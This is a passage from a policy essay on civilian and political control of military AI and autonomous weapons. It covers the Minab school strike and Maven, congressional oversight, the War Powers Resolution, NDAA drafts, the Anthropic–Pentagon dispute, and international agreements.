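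Public information about Maven's accuracy is old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which the system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. It may well have improved since, but outsiders can't tell by how much. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. The harm increased, though this doesn't show that AI was the cause.

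### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while other counts exceed 175. The mission attributed the attack to the United States. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The State Department rejected the mission's report, and the Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility. But American officials have told reporters that US forces were responsible and that the targeting data was out of date.

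A July letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), summarises press reports about how this happened. As early as 2019, an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. But the analyst recorded this in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the database used to develop targets. Officials reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Other reports said that staff ignored warnings that the intelligence was old, for "expediency".

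AI's role is less certain. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. In October, Bloomberg published an investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), that drew on people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it, among other sites, for attack. These people said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

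Both accounts can be true. People failed to correct the record, Maven turned the record into a recommendation, and other people trusted the recommendation. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon has published nothing that confirms or contradicts this.

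It is also unclear whether a language model was involved. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for purposes including target identification. In *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. The source had an obvious interest in saying so, but the *Journal*'s report covered the whole campaign and doesn't connect Claude to the school.

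Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether staff would have caught the mistake without Maven. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one on misidentified people in 2021 that killed at least 10. The military can make such mistakes without AI. The Pentagon has not released figures on how many wrong targets staff approved per thousand with and without Maven, so outsiders cannot tell whether it makes these mistakes more or less common.

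Time pressure is a weak excuse for this target, because a school doesn't move and, according to the senators, the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The repeated reviews are more worrying, because reviewers who rely on the same outdated database can all miss the same mistake.

An outdated database could also lead to attacks on nuclear-related targets despite a president's ban. For example, it might still list a radar as ordinary air defence two years after the enemy had connected it to a nuclear warning system.

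### What Congress has asked

Two weeks after the strike, Representative Jason Crow and 120 other House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it (Office of Congressman Jason Crow, *Crow, 120 Members Demand Answers on School Strike in Iran*, 2026). In April, Crow and two colleagues called the Pentagon's reply "completely unacceptable" and said Hegseth was refusing to answer (Office of Congressman Jason Crow, *Crow, Jacobs, Ansari Blast Unacceptable Response from DoD on Civilian Harm*, 2026).

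The 25 senators demanded the full investigation, an unclassified version for the public, and a plan to prevent a repeat, all by July 20. Later that month one of them, Tim Kaine of Virginia, asked who still had to sign off on the report (Kaine 2026). He also asked how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens to the target after they do. This last question is probably the most useful for civilian control, because the answer would apply to every target in the database.

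According to press reports that the senators cite, investigators submitted their findings in April, but in July a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes. The elections took place on November 3, and O'Connor wrote on November 26 that the Pentagon had not yet released the findings.

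If Bloomberg's sources are right, both civilian appointees and military officers at the top of the Pentagon had the findings, but legislators did not, and neither did voters when they went to the polls. The gap in knowledge was therefore not mainly between soldiers and civilians.

### Staff, records and second opinions

Civilian officials could judge targets and advice better if they had technical staff independent of the command whose system was being checked. Such staff could ask how old the data was, what the software had left out, and whether it would make the same recommendation if the question were changed. The Pentagon has instead halved the office that oversees weapons tests. According to the Office of Congressman Jason Crow, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had also defunded civilian-protection programmes required by Congress. Bloomberg reported that specialists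 in civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

Independent checks may take less time than officers fear. If one check takes half an hour, ten analysts working ten-hour days could check 1,000 targets in five days. That would have fitted into the weeks of planning before the war. Afterwards the United States and Israel hit roughly 400 targets a day, which would have required 20 analysts. Half an hour is too long for a missile launcher that is about to drive away, so the analysts would have to concentrate on buildings and other fixed sites.

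Some targeting experts suggest using software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person, The Decoder reports. The school had its own website, so such a check might have caught the mistake without secret intelligence. If the software flagged 80 percent of wrong targets and 5 percent of valid ones, then in a list of 1,000 targets with 20 mistakes, it would flag 16 wrong targets and 49 valid ones. At half an hour per target, analysts could examine those 65 in about 33 hours, instead of 500 for the whole list, but the software would miss four wrong targets.

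Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

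Checking the results requires a record of how each target was chosen. It should show where the label came from, when someone last confirmed it, who disagreed, which version of the software made the recommendation and who approved it. But a record alone achieves little. In the Minab case, the analyst's doubt was on file for years. The targeting software could hold back each target until a named person had answered every open objection.

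Secrecy limits who can read such records, because an enemy who obtained them would learn how the United States finds its targets. Officers might also write less frankly if they expected Congress to read their notes. The public could get a summary, while the full records went to a few officials and legislators with security clearances, who would need enough time and technical help to understand them.

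Officials can also ask a second team to argue against the first. The computer scientist David Parnas did something similar on his own initiative in the 1980s when, as Lindsay recounts, he resigned from a panel advising President Reagan's missile defence programme and published his objections. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war, and that its designers would have to guess how the enemy's weapons behaved. This gave the public an expert assessment independent of the people running the programme.

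A rival assessment has greater drawbacks in a crisis, because it may take days and it reveals a secret plan to more people. Leaders may also choose whichever answer they prefer. If both teams use the same model and database, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. It makes sense to save this method for a few large questions, such as whether an enemy would mistake an air campaign for an attack on its nuclear forces, and to ask them while the campaign is still being planned.

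## Laws, budgets and supplier contracts

Legislators don't command military forces and usually learn of a strike after it has happened. But they can authorise hostilities or refuse to, forbid particular uses of force, attach conditions to funding, require reports and question officials. They can stop an operation by passing a law or refusing to fund it. Reports and hearings can't stop an operation, but they help legislators learn what the military is doing so that they can decide what to forbid.

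The most forceful way Congress can use its budget power is to cut off funds, as it did in 1973 for American combat in Indochina from August 15, which stopped the bombing of Cambodia. Other funding conditions are minor. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a committee draft of the NDAA for fiscal 2027, would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. In the NDAA for fiscal 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the defense secretary's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. In Feaver's model, withholding travel money is a small penalty, so it probably works only on officials who gain little by refusing to comply.

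A ban is harder to pass because the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a president who keeps the votes of 34 of the 100 senators can block a ban. In 2019 both chambers voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. President Trump vetoed the resolution, and the Senate's vote to override him, 53 to 45, fell short of two thirds.

### Hostilities without soldiers at risk

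Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to make presidents seek its approval for military action. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours. If Congress hasn't authorised the operation after 60 days, the president must end it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. The resolution doesn't define hostilities, and presidents have used that omission to avoid its limits.

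American forces began to attack Libya on March 19, 2011. By late May the 60 days allowed by the War Powers Resolution had run out, and Congress had not authorised the operation. NATO was in command by then, but American planes were still refuelling allied bombers and American aircraft, including armed drones, were hitting targets. The Obama administration argued that this did not amount to hostilities. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators in June that the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using only modest force. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department reportedly disagreed with him, but Obama took Koh's side.

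On June 24 the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, then 238 to 180 against cutting off most of its funding. The campaign continued until October without congressional approval.

Koh's narrow reading of "hostilities" has some historical support, since Congress wrote the War Powers Resolution to prevent another Vietnam, where tens of thousands of Americans had died. But it conflicts with the word's ordinary meaning, because a country that bombs another for months is engaged in hostilities even if the other side cannot shoot back.

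Autonomous weapons make this disagreement more important because they can remove the danger to American forces. If the 60-day limit depends only on danger to Americans, a president can avoid it by replacing crews with machines. Koh's version leaves some protection in the most dangerous cases, because he also considered the risk of escalation. Drone attacks on Chinese patrol boats, for example, would put no American crew at risk but could easily start a larger war.

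The Trump administration used a narrower test in the autumn of 2025. By early November, its strikes on suspected drug boats had gone on for about 60 days. It told Congress that the strikes were not hostilities, because drones carried out most of them and the people on the boats could not endanger American personnel. On that reading, a long drone campaign against a nuclear power might not start the 60-day clock until the enemy threatened American forces. The Constitution may still require a vote, since government lawyers accepted in 2011 that an operation could need Congress's approval in advance if it was large and long enough. But presidents' lawyers usually judge whether an operation meets that test, and courts have mostly stayed out of such disputes.

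Congress could close the gap by defining hostilities according to what American weapons do, so that a drone attack on another state's forces would count even though the drone has no crew. The definition would need an exception for shooting down incoming missiles and drones, because otherwise a ship's automatic gun could start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock.

### A parliament that has to say yes

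In Germany, a majority of legislators must approve a military deployment before it starts, except in an emergency. If 45 percent of them supported a drone campaign and 55 percent opposed it, the government could not begin it. With the same split in the United States, the president could begin the campaign, veto the majority's resolution against it, and continue. Legislative deadlock therefore keeps the German government out of a conflict but allows the American president to carry on.

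German courts have also read the requirement broadly. In 2008 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have asked the Bundestag for approval before letting German crew members fly in NATO surveillance planes over Turkey in 2003, around the time of the Iraq war. The planes carried no weapons, but the court found it enough that the government had concrete reason to expect the crews to become involved in fighting. The court would probably have been skeptical of Koh's argument.

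Drones could create gaps in the German system too. The 2005 law covers soldiers who take part in armed operations, so lawyers might argue over whether it applies to a mission whose operators never leave Germany. The mandate also caps the number of troops, which hardly limits a force in which 50 people look after 1,000 drones. It could also cap the number of armed drones or name the kinds of target they may attack. The Bundestag can only accept or reject the government's request, but a government that needs the votes will usually negotiate the wording first.

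The Bundestag has almost always approved the military missions that governments have proposed. Its consent still matters, because governments may avoid proposing missions it would reject. The budget committee has at times been a more visible obstacle. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, refused to support arming the military's leased Heron drones, and the committee released the money only in April 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. A parliament can therefore hold up a whole class of weapon without passing a law, though anyone who thinks Germany needed the drones sooner will see the delay as harmful.

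### What the Pentagon must already report

American law contains several reporting duties on autonomous weapons, all of them recent. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace how Congress added to them year by year:

- Since the law for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the change.
- Under the law for fiscal 2025, it must report every year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver.
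- Since the law for fiscal 2026, it must also send the 30-day notice of any waiver of the senior review. The notice has to be unclassified, though it can have a secret annex, and must give the expected duration.

The last duty has a gap because the Pentagon does not have to give further notice if it expects a waiver to last six months and then extends it for three years. A waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the annual reports either. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress require an update whenever a waiver runs past its expected end date, and regular updates on waivers with no end date. These updates would take little effort and would not reduce commanders' authority.

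Another provision requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, by January 2028. A program with 40 users would fall below that threshold even if it helped choose every target in a war.

These duties give civilian control only limited support. Legislators usually learn what appointed officials have approved after the fact, and have to pass a law if they object. The duties also cover weapons rather than operations, so a complete annual report could list every approved drone without mentioning that an admiral had sent 200 of them to a disputed reef.

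### The Senate committee's text of June 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much more into law. It approved its draft of the NDAA by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's rules on autonomy and military AI would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, as the existing directive does. Commanders and operators would also need to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force."

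Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its attack. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also write the Pentagon's senior review into law. This may be its most important effect on political control, because the executive branch can rewrite a directive, as Trump ordered it to do in June, but not a statute.

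Congress would require the director of operational test and evaluation to ensure that systems work against adversaries who adapt. This would add to the work of an office that had already lost about half its staff, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two thirds.

A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could help estimate the chance that an encounter ends in an unintended attack, a figure that is now missing. Suppose units log 50 near misses in 10,000 patrols, and investigators estimate that one near miss in 50 would have led to an attack with worse luck. The risk is then about 1 in 10,000 per patrol. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error to be confident that the rate was no higher than that. The estimate depends on accurate reporting and would be too low if units hid near misses.

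The draft also prohibits the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." This would rule out an American version of Perimeter that could launch without an officer's decision, but not the use of software to warn the president of incoming missiles.

### The bills behind it and what it left out

Most of the text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the base draft. The draft also includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

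Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines the phrase as the ability of "a human commander or operator" to understand, supervise and stop a weapon and keep it within the law. Like the directive, the bill therefore concerns human control rather than political control. It also requires a way to intervene only "when appropriate given system design." On a reading generous to the Pentagon, an engineer could avoid this requirement by designing a drone without a data link.

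Other parts of the bill are stricter. The test director would have to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision, after an independent team had tried to jam and deceive it. Testers would have to repeat their work after each significant software update. Units would have to report cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if it never fired. They would not have to report an attack that followed the rules but provoked a rival, so the repository in Kelly's bill would include many accidents but not inadvertent escalation.

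Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is closer to political control. The bill covers both weapons and software that recommends targets for lethal force, so it would reach a system like Maven. An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each application in writing. The Pentagon would then have to notify both armed services committees at least 15 days before first using a new category of application, and name the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances it could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards. The 15 days would give legislators a short time to object before a weapon or targeting program was used in war. But because notice is required only for a new category, the committees might not be told about later applications in the same category.

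According to the Arms Control Association, the committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. It also chose less specific protection against domestic surveillance than other Democrats had proposed. Senators Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff had their own bills. Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons too, which would reduce the incentive to label a weapon semi-autonomous. The committee's text doesn't directly address the existing waivers, so the Pentagon could argue that it may still waive the review in urgent cases.

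The Arms Control Association reads the committee's text as largely endorsing autonomous weapons, and the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. None of the requirements described above gives an elected official a role in deciding when to use such a weapon.

### The House version and the text of December 8

The House took a looser approach. In May, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* directed the Pentagon to write a new policy and listed the subjects the policy had to cover.

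| | Senate committee, June 2026 | House subcommittee, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Sets standards for human judgment and responsibility in law | Orders the Pentagon to update its policy within a year |
| Stopping a weapon | Requires ways to intervene and end an attack | Asks for "realistic and combat-effective" rules on intervention and override |
| Incidents | Repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Protection for people who report; fixes for department-wide problems before use continues |
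| Nuclear launch | Bans AI from the decision | Not part of the section on weapons policy |

The House language is better in some respects. It expressly covers software for planning operations, developing targets and recommending attacks, and it calls for reports twice a year through 2032 on which systems the Pentagon approved, restricted or suspended. A version from later in the summer also calls for procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. But Congress would let the Pentagon, which it is supposed to control, set the standards.

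A detailed law on autonomous weapons may be out of date within two years, but a vague one lets the Pentagon judge its own compliance. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a strict law could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to review it. This is sensible provided the old standards stay in force when Congress misses the deadline, as it often does.

The full Senate never passed the committee's version. On July 14 it voted 50 to 46 to take up the bill, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but the motion needed 60 votes. The House passed its own version on July 22. Committee leaders then negotiated a common text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8.

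On that day it was still a bill, since both chambers had yet to pass the negotiated text and the president had yet to sign it. The Senate committee's announcement does not list the AI provisions that survived, so the June text is evidence of what a committee majority wanted, not of what the Pentagon must do. The opening parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), published the same day, do include sections on autonomy for uncrewed ships, standards for autonomous weapons against small drones, and deputies for the test director. Unless the bill becomes law, the directive and the older reporting duties remain in force.

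The House text also contains legislation on the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. Bundling helps a clause on autonomous weapons survive, because a president is unlikely to veto the whole package over it. But most members will never vote on the clause by itself, so voters will have trouble telling who supported it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

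Congress took up the subject partly because of a contract dispute. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies. Anthropic allowed many military uses of its Claude models, including intelligence analysis and planning, but it still barred customers from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

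On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that contained the phrase "speed wins" and told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons with no person involved, and that AI could assemble scattered, legally bought data about Americans into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier could not dictate which lawful operations the military carried out.

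Late in February Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to agree. Officials threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production. The company refused, and Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

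On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The government's supply-chain powers exist mainly to keep out saboteurs and foreign adversaries, and it was not previously known to have used them publicly against an American company in this way. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI said the terms still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. The war with Iran began the next day, and Central Command reportedly used Claude in it.

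Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public position. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate label, issued under another law, while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the military's needs in wartime than to the company's financial losses. Neither ruling was a final decision on who was right.

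The Senate committee's draft followed in June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked it to the dispute and reported that it would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The draft resembles the company's limit on surveillance but is looser on weapons, because appropriate human judgment is compatible with a drone that picks its own targets.

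### Whether a supplier may refuse

The Pentagon is right that voters did not choose Anthropic. A company that can decide which operations its software supports has some power over war, and voters cannot remove its executives. It could also change its terms during a military campaign. If elected leaders have a right to be wrong, it seems odd to let a contractor correct them.

The Pentagon's demand did not necessarily carry the authority of the voters. Hegseth is an appointed civilian, and Congress had not passed a law requiring AI companies to sell without conditions. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar claim in 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep production going during the Korean War. The court ruled that he could not do this without authority from Congress, even though he was elected and the country was at war. The comparison is imperfect because Truman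 took over private property, while Trump and Hegseth cut off a supplier and cited existing laws. But the ruling still counts against the idea that "elected government" means the president alone.

The term "lawful use" is also weaker than it sounds. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the executive branch issued the directive that governs them. Executive branch lawyers are also the first to decide what the law allows, as they did with "hostilities". A promise to stay within the law therefore restrains the Pentagon only as far as Congress has legislated, and on autonomous weapons Congress has mostly imposed reporting duties.

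The company's refusal to sell was not a veto, because the government could have ended the contract and bought another model. Few people would have disputed its right to do so. The supply-chain label went further, because it threatened the company's business with other military contractors. If officials can do that to a firm that states its limits openly, other firms may keep quiet about faults in their own models, and the Pentagon would lose information it needs.

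Contract limits are a poor substitute for law because they bind only one company, can disappear in the next negotiation, and may be secret. But having no such limits can leave military decisions to a supplier. By his own account, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to switch on SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet coverage near Sevastopol for an attack on Russia's fleet, because he feared a major escalation. He may have been right about the danger, but this kind of judgement belongs to elected leaders, and it fell to him because no government had arranged otherwise. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, which gave officials more say.

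### Expertise and control

These quarrels stem from a problem that Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl describe in their 2020 book, *The Governor's Dilemma*. A government that lacks a skill has to rely on someone who has it. More capable helpers are harder to control, and tight control tends to make them less useful. Defence ministries used to rely mainly on the officer corps. For AI, they also rely on a handful of companies whose engineers understand the models far better than any official does.

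A supplier has more power over the government when it is harder to replace. Let *L* be the burden that the supplier's limits place on the government, and *S* the burden of switching to another company. The government accepts the limits as long as *L* is smaller than *S*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 30. If only one leading model runs on the military's classified networks, *S* might be 100, and the government accepts the limits. If a rival's model is already installed, *S* might fall to 20, and the government switches.

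Claude was for a time the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks, which helps explain why the dispute became so bitter. Trump's June memorandum ordered faster purchases from several vendors, and the U.S. Senate's draft contains sections on competition in AI procurement and on alternative models. More suppliers should give officials more control over each one without threats. Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, and other companies carried on the work, which suggests that a single refusal seldom stops a programme.

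If five companies compete for the same contract, however, each has a reason to drop its limits on use before the others do. This gives officials strong control over their suppliers, but it doesn't help Congress control the officials. To do that, legislators would have to write limits that apply to every supplier, yet much of what they know about military AI comes from the department that wants to use it or the companies that want to sell it. Congress still has the Government Accountability Office, but in 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on such subjects.

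## Political control in other states and agreements between rivals

How a crisis unfolds depends on whether the rival's leaders control their weapons, as well as on how well American politicians control theirs. If drones from two navies start fighting near a disputed reef and only one government can call its drones back, the other side's drones may keep attacking. The most dangerous rivals of the United States are China and Russia, where voters have no realistic chance of removing the leader.

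### Beijing and Moscow

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the party. The party's Central Military Commission runs them. Its chairman, Xi Jinping, is a career politician who also leads the party, and he has the final word. In most units a political commissar shares authority with the commander. Since 2023 the party has expelled two former defence ministers and a vice chairman of the commission, officially for corruption. In Feaver's terms, an officer who disobeys Xi should therefore expect a heavy penalty.

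A leader who can punish anyone may still not know what the military is doing. In January 2011, the Chinese air force test-flew a new stealth fighter hours before President Hu Jintao met the American defense secretary, Robert Gates. Gates said the civilian leaders had seemed surprised. In 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States until a fighter shot it down, and President Biden later said that Xi Jinping hadn't known it was there. Both claims come from Americans who had to guess what Chinese leaders knew, but they are plausible. Harsh punishment may make the problem worse, because it gives officers a reason to hide their mistakes.

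The Russian president commands the armed forces and appoints and dismisses the top officers. Formally, the upper house of parliament must consent before troops fight abroad, much as the Bundestag must in Germany. The Russian upper house consented unanimously on February 22, 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Putin also relied on Wagner, a private army outside the normal chain of command. In June 2023 he lost control of thousands of its fighters for a day, despite having almost no formal limits on his power. The fighters seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove towards Moscow before their leader called them back.

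Leaders who fear a repeat may prefer obedient machines to soldiers, and Horowitz asks whether autocracies will try to centralise control through AI.

Russia has shown interest in nuclear weapons without crews. In 2018 Putin described an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, later named Poseidon. The American general in charge of bombers, by contrast, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. This difference doesn't prove that autocracy is the cause of Russia's interest, since Horowitz also suggests that Russia takes more risks with automation because it feels weaker in conventional forces.

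### Whether the leader has to be elected

Preventing an accidental war seems to require someone, elected or not, who has authority over all the forces, quickly learns what has happened, wants to avoid a war, and can make the forces stop. Xi could meet those conditions as well as an American president could, and he wouldn't have to win over a legislature first.

The studies of dictatorships by Weeks and Kim suggest that the risk of deliberate war depends on whether anyone can restrain the leader. The central control that would let Putin stop an unintended clash also let him invade Ukraine, with nobody in Moscow able to prevent it. Under Xi's recent predecessors, China resembled what Weeks calls a machine, in which senior colleagues could punish the leader. Xi has since abolished the presidential term limit and removed many possible rivals, which moves China closer to the rule of a boss.

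The argument from stability therefore depends on a central political authority that can restrain the forces, and on some way to restrain that authority. Elections are one way to restrain it, though a party leadership can sometimes do so too. The argument from accountability to voters is separate.

Open politics also has the practical advantage that foreigners can read about it. Chinese intelligence officers can follow a Bundestag debate on the limits of a drone mission, but their German counterparts have no public record of what the Central Military Commission told its admirals.

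### What a rival can check

Past arms control relied on things that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical. A 1987 treaty banned only one, the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz think nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers who study how a neural network reaches its answers don't yet have methods that experts everywhere would accept as proof.

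The results of even a perfect software test would soon be out of date. If a treaty banned a targeting program and a tenth of a rival's 1,000 drones carried it anyway, inspectors who examined 29 drones at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But the rival could remove the program before the inspectors came and reload it an hour after they left. Converting a permitted missile into a banned SS-20 that quickly would have been much harder.

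Political control is harder still to verify, because much of it consists of orders and habits. An inspector might confirm that a drone needs a code from the capital without learning who holds the code, or whether the minister ever refuses to give it. If Blair was right that the codes for American Minuteman missiles were set to eight zeros, the missiles' locks would have passed an inspection while providing almost no control.

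A government can signal that it controls its drones in ways that would be hard to fake. Suppose two rivals agree that each may, without warning, choose an hour at which the other must recall its drones. Suppose also that a government with real control succeeds 95 percent of the time, and one without it succeeds 10 percent of the time. If a rival initially thinks real control is as likely as not, one successful recall should raise its estimate to about 90 percent. To test political control as well, the request should go to the leader's office, since otherwise an admiral could recall the drones without telling anyone in the capital. The test would still reveal little about what happens when someone jams the link to the drones.

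Keeping weapons at a distance is another useful signal. Satellites and radar can confirm that a navy keeps its armed drones 100 kilometres from the reef, and that distance gives the rival warning time whether or not it trusts the navy's software. A government that publicly punishes a commander for breaking a limit also gives some evidence that it enforces the limit. A promise to keep humans in control is easy to make, so it proves little by itself.

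### The nuclear promise of 2024

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement had no legal force and provided for no inspections, and Russia was not part of it.

The wording requires a human decision, but neither leader specified whose. A system like Perimeter, with a junior officer in a bunker who could still refuse to launch, would arguably comply. American policy was stricter. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing decisions by the president." The ban on AI launch decisions in the Senate committee's draft would turn part of that promise into law, but it doesn't name the president.

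Governments don't agree on what human control means. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report that some may take it to mean that a person must approve an action, and others that a person only watches and can step in. States have also not specified which steps before a launch need human oversight. If software wrongly reports an attack and a president orders retaliation, a human has made the decision, but on false information. To reduce that danger, the Arms Control Association favors keeping warning systems separate from launch systems, so that a person must carry the information from one to the other.

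Chinese and American definitions of a nuclear command system also differ. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American one also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. Negotiators from the two countries could therefore agree to keep AI out of "nuclear command" without agreeing on which systems that covers.

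The statement still has some value because officials on both sides can cite its agreed wording against anyone who proposes an automatic launch system. Horowitz also treats it as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz, but China and Russia have not. The voluntary declaration calls for measures including testing, training, and ways to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour.

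The declaration comes closer to political control than the Lima statement does, because it calls for "senior officials" to oversee the most consequential military AI, including weapons. But a general is a senior official, so a state could comply without involving a politician. The Arms Control Association describes the initiative as recommending a human in the loop for all nuclear decisions. That recommendation was in the February 2023 version but not in the revised text of November 2023, which countries then endorsed.

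The declaration came out at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague, where about 60 countries, including China, also joined a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

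The summit texts also mostly concern human responsibility and leave each state to decide which person is responsible. Their main weakness for strategic stability is that they record agreement between states that were never likely to fight each other with drones, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, although such agreement may spread good practices.

### The UN talks

The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and have discussed autonomous weapons at its meetings in Geneva since 2014. But the convention is meant to protect civilians and soldiers from particular weapons, and the Arms Control Association observes that the nuclear risks of autonomous weapons have received much less attention.

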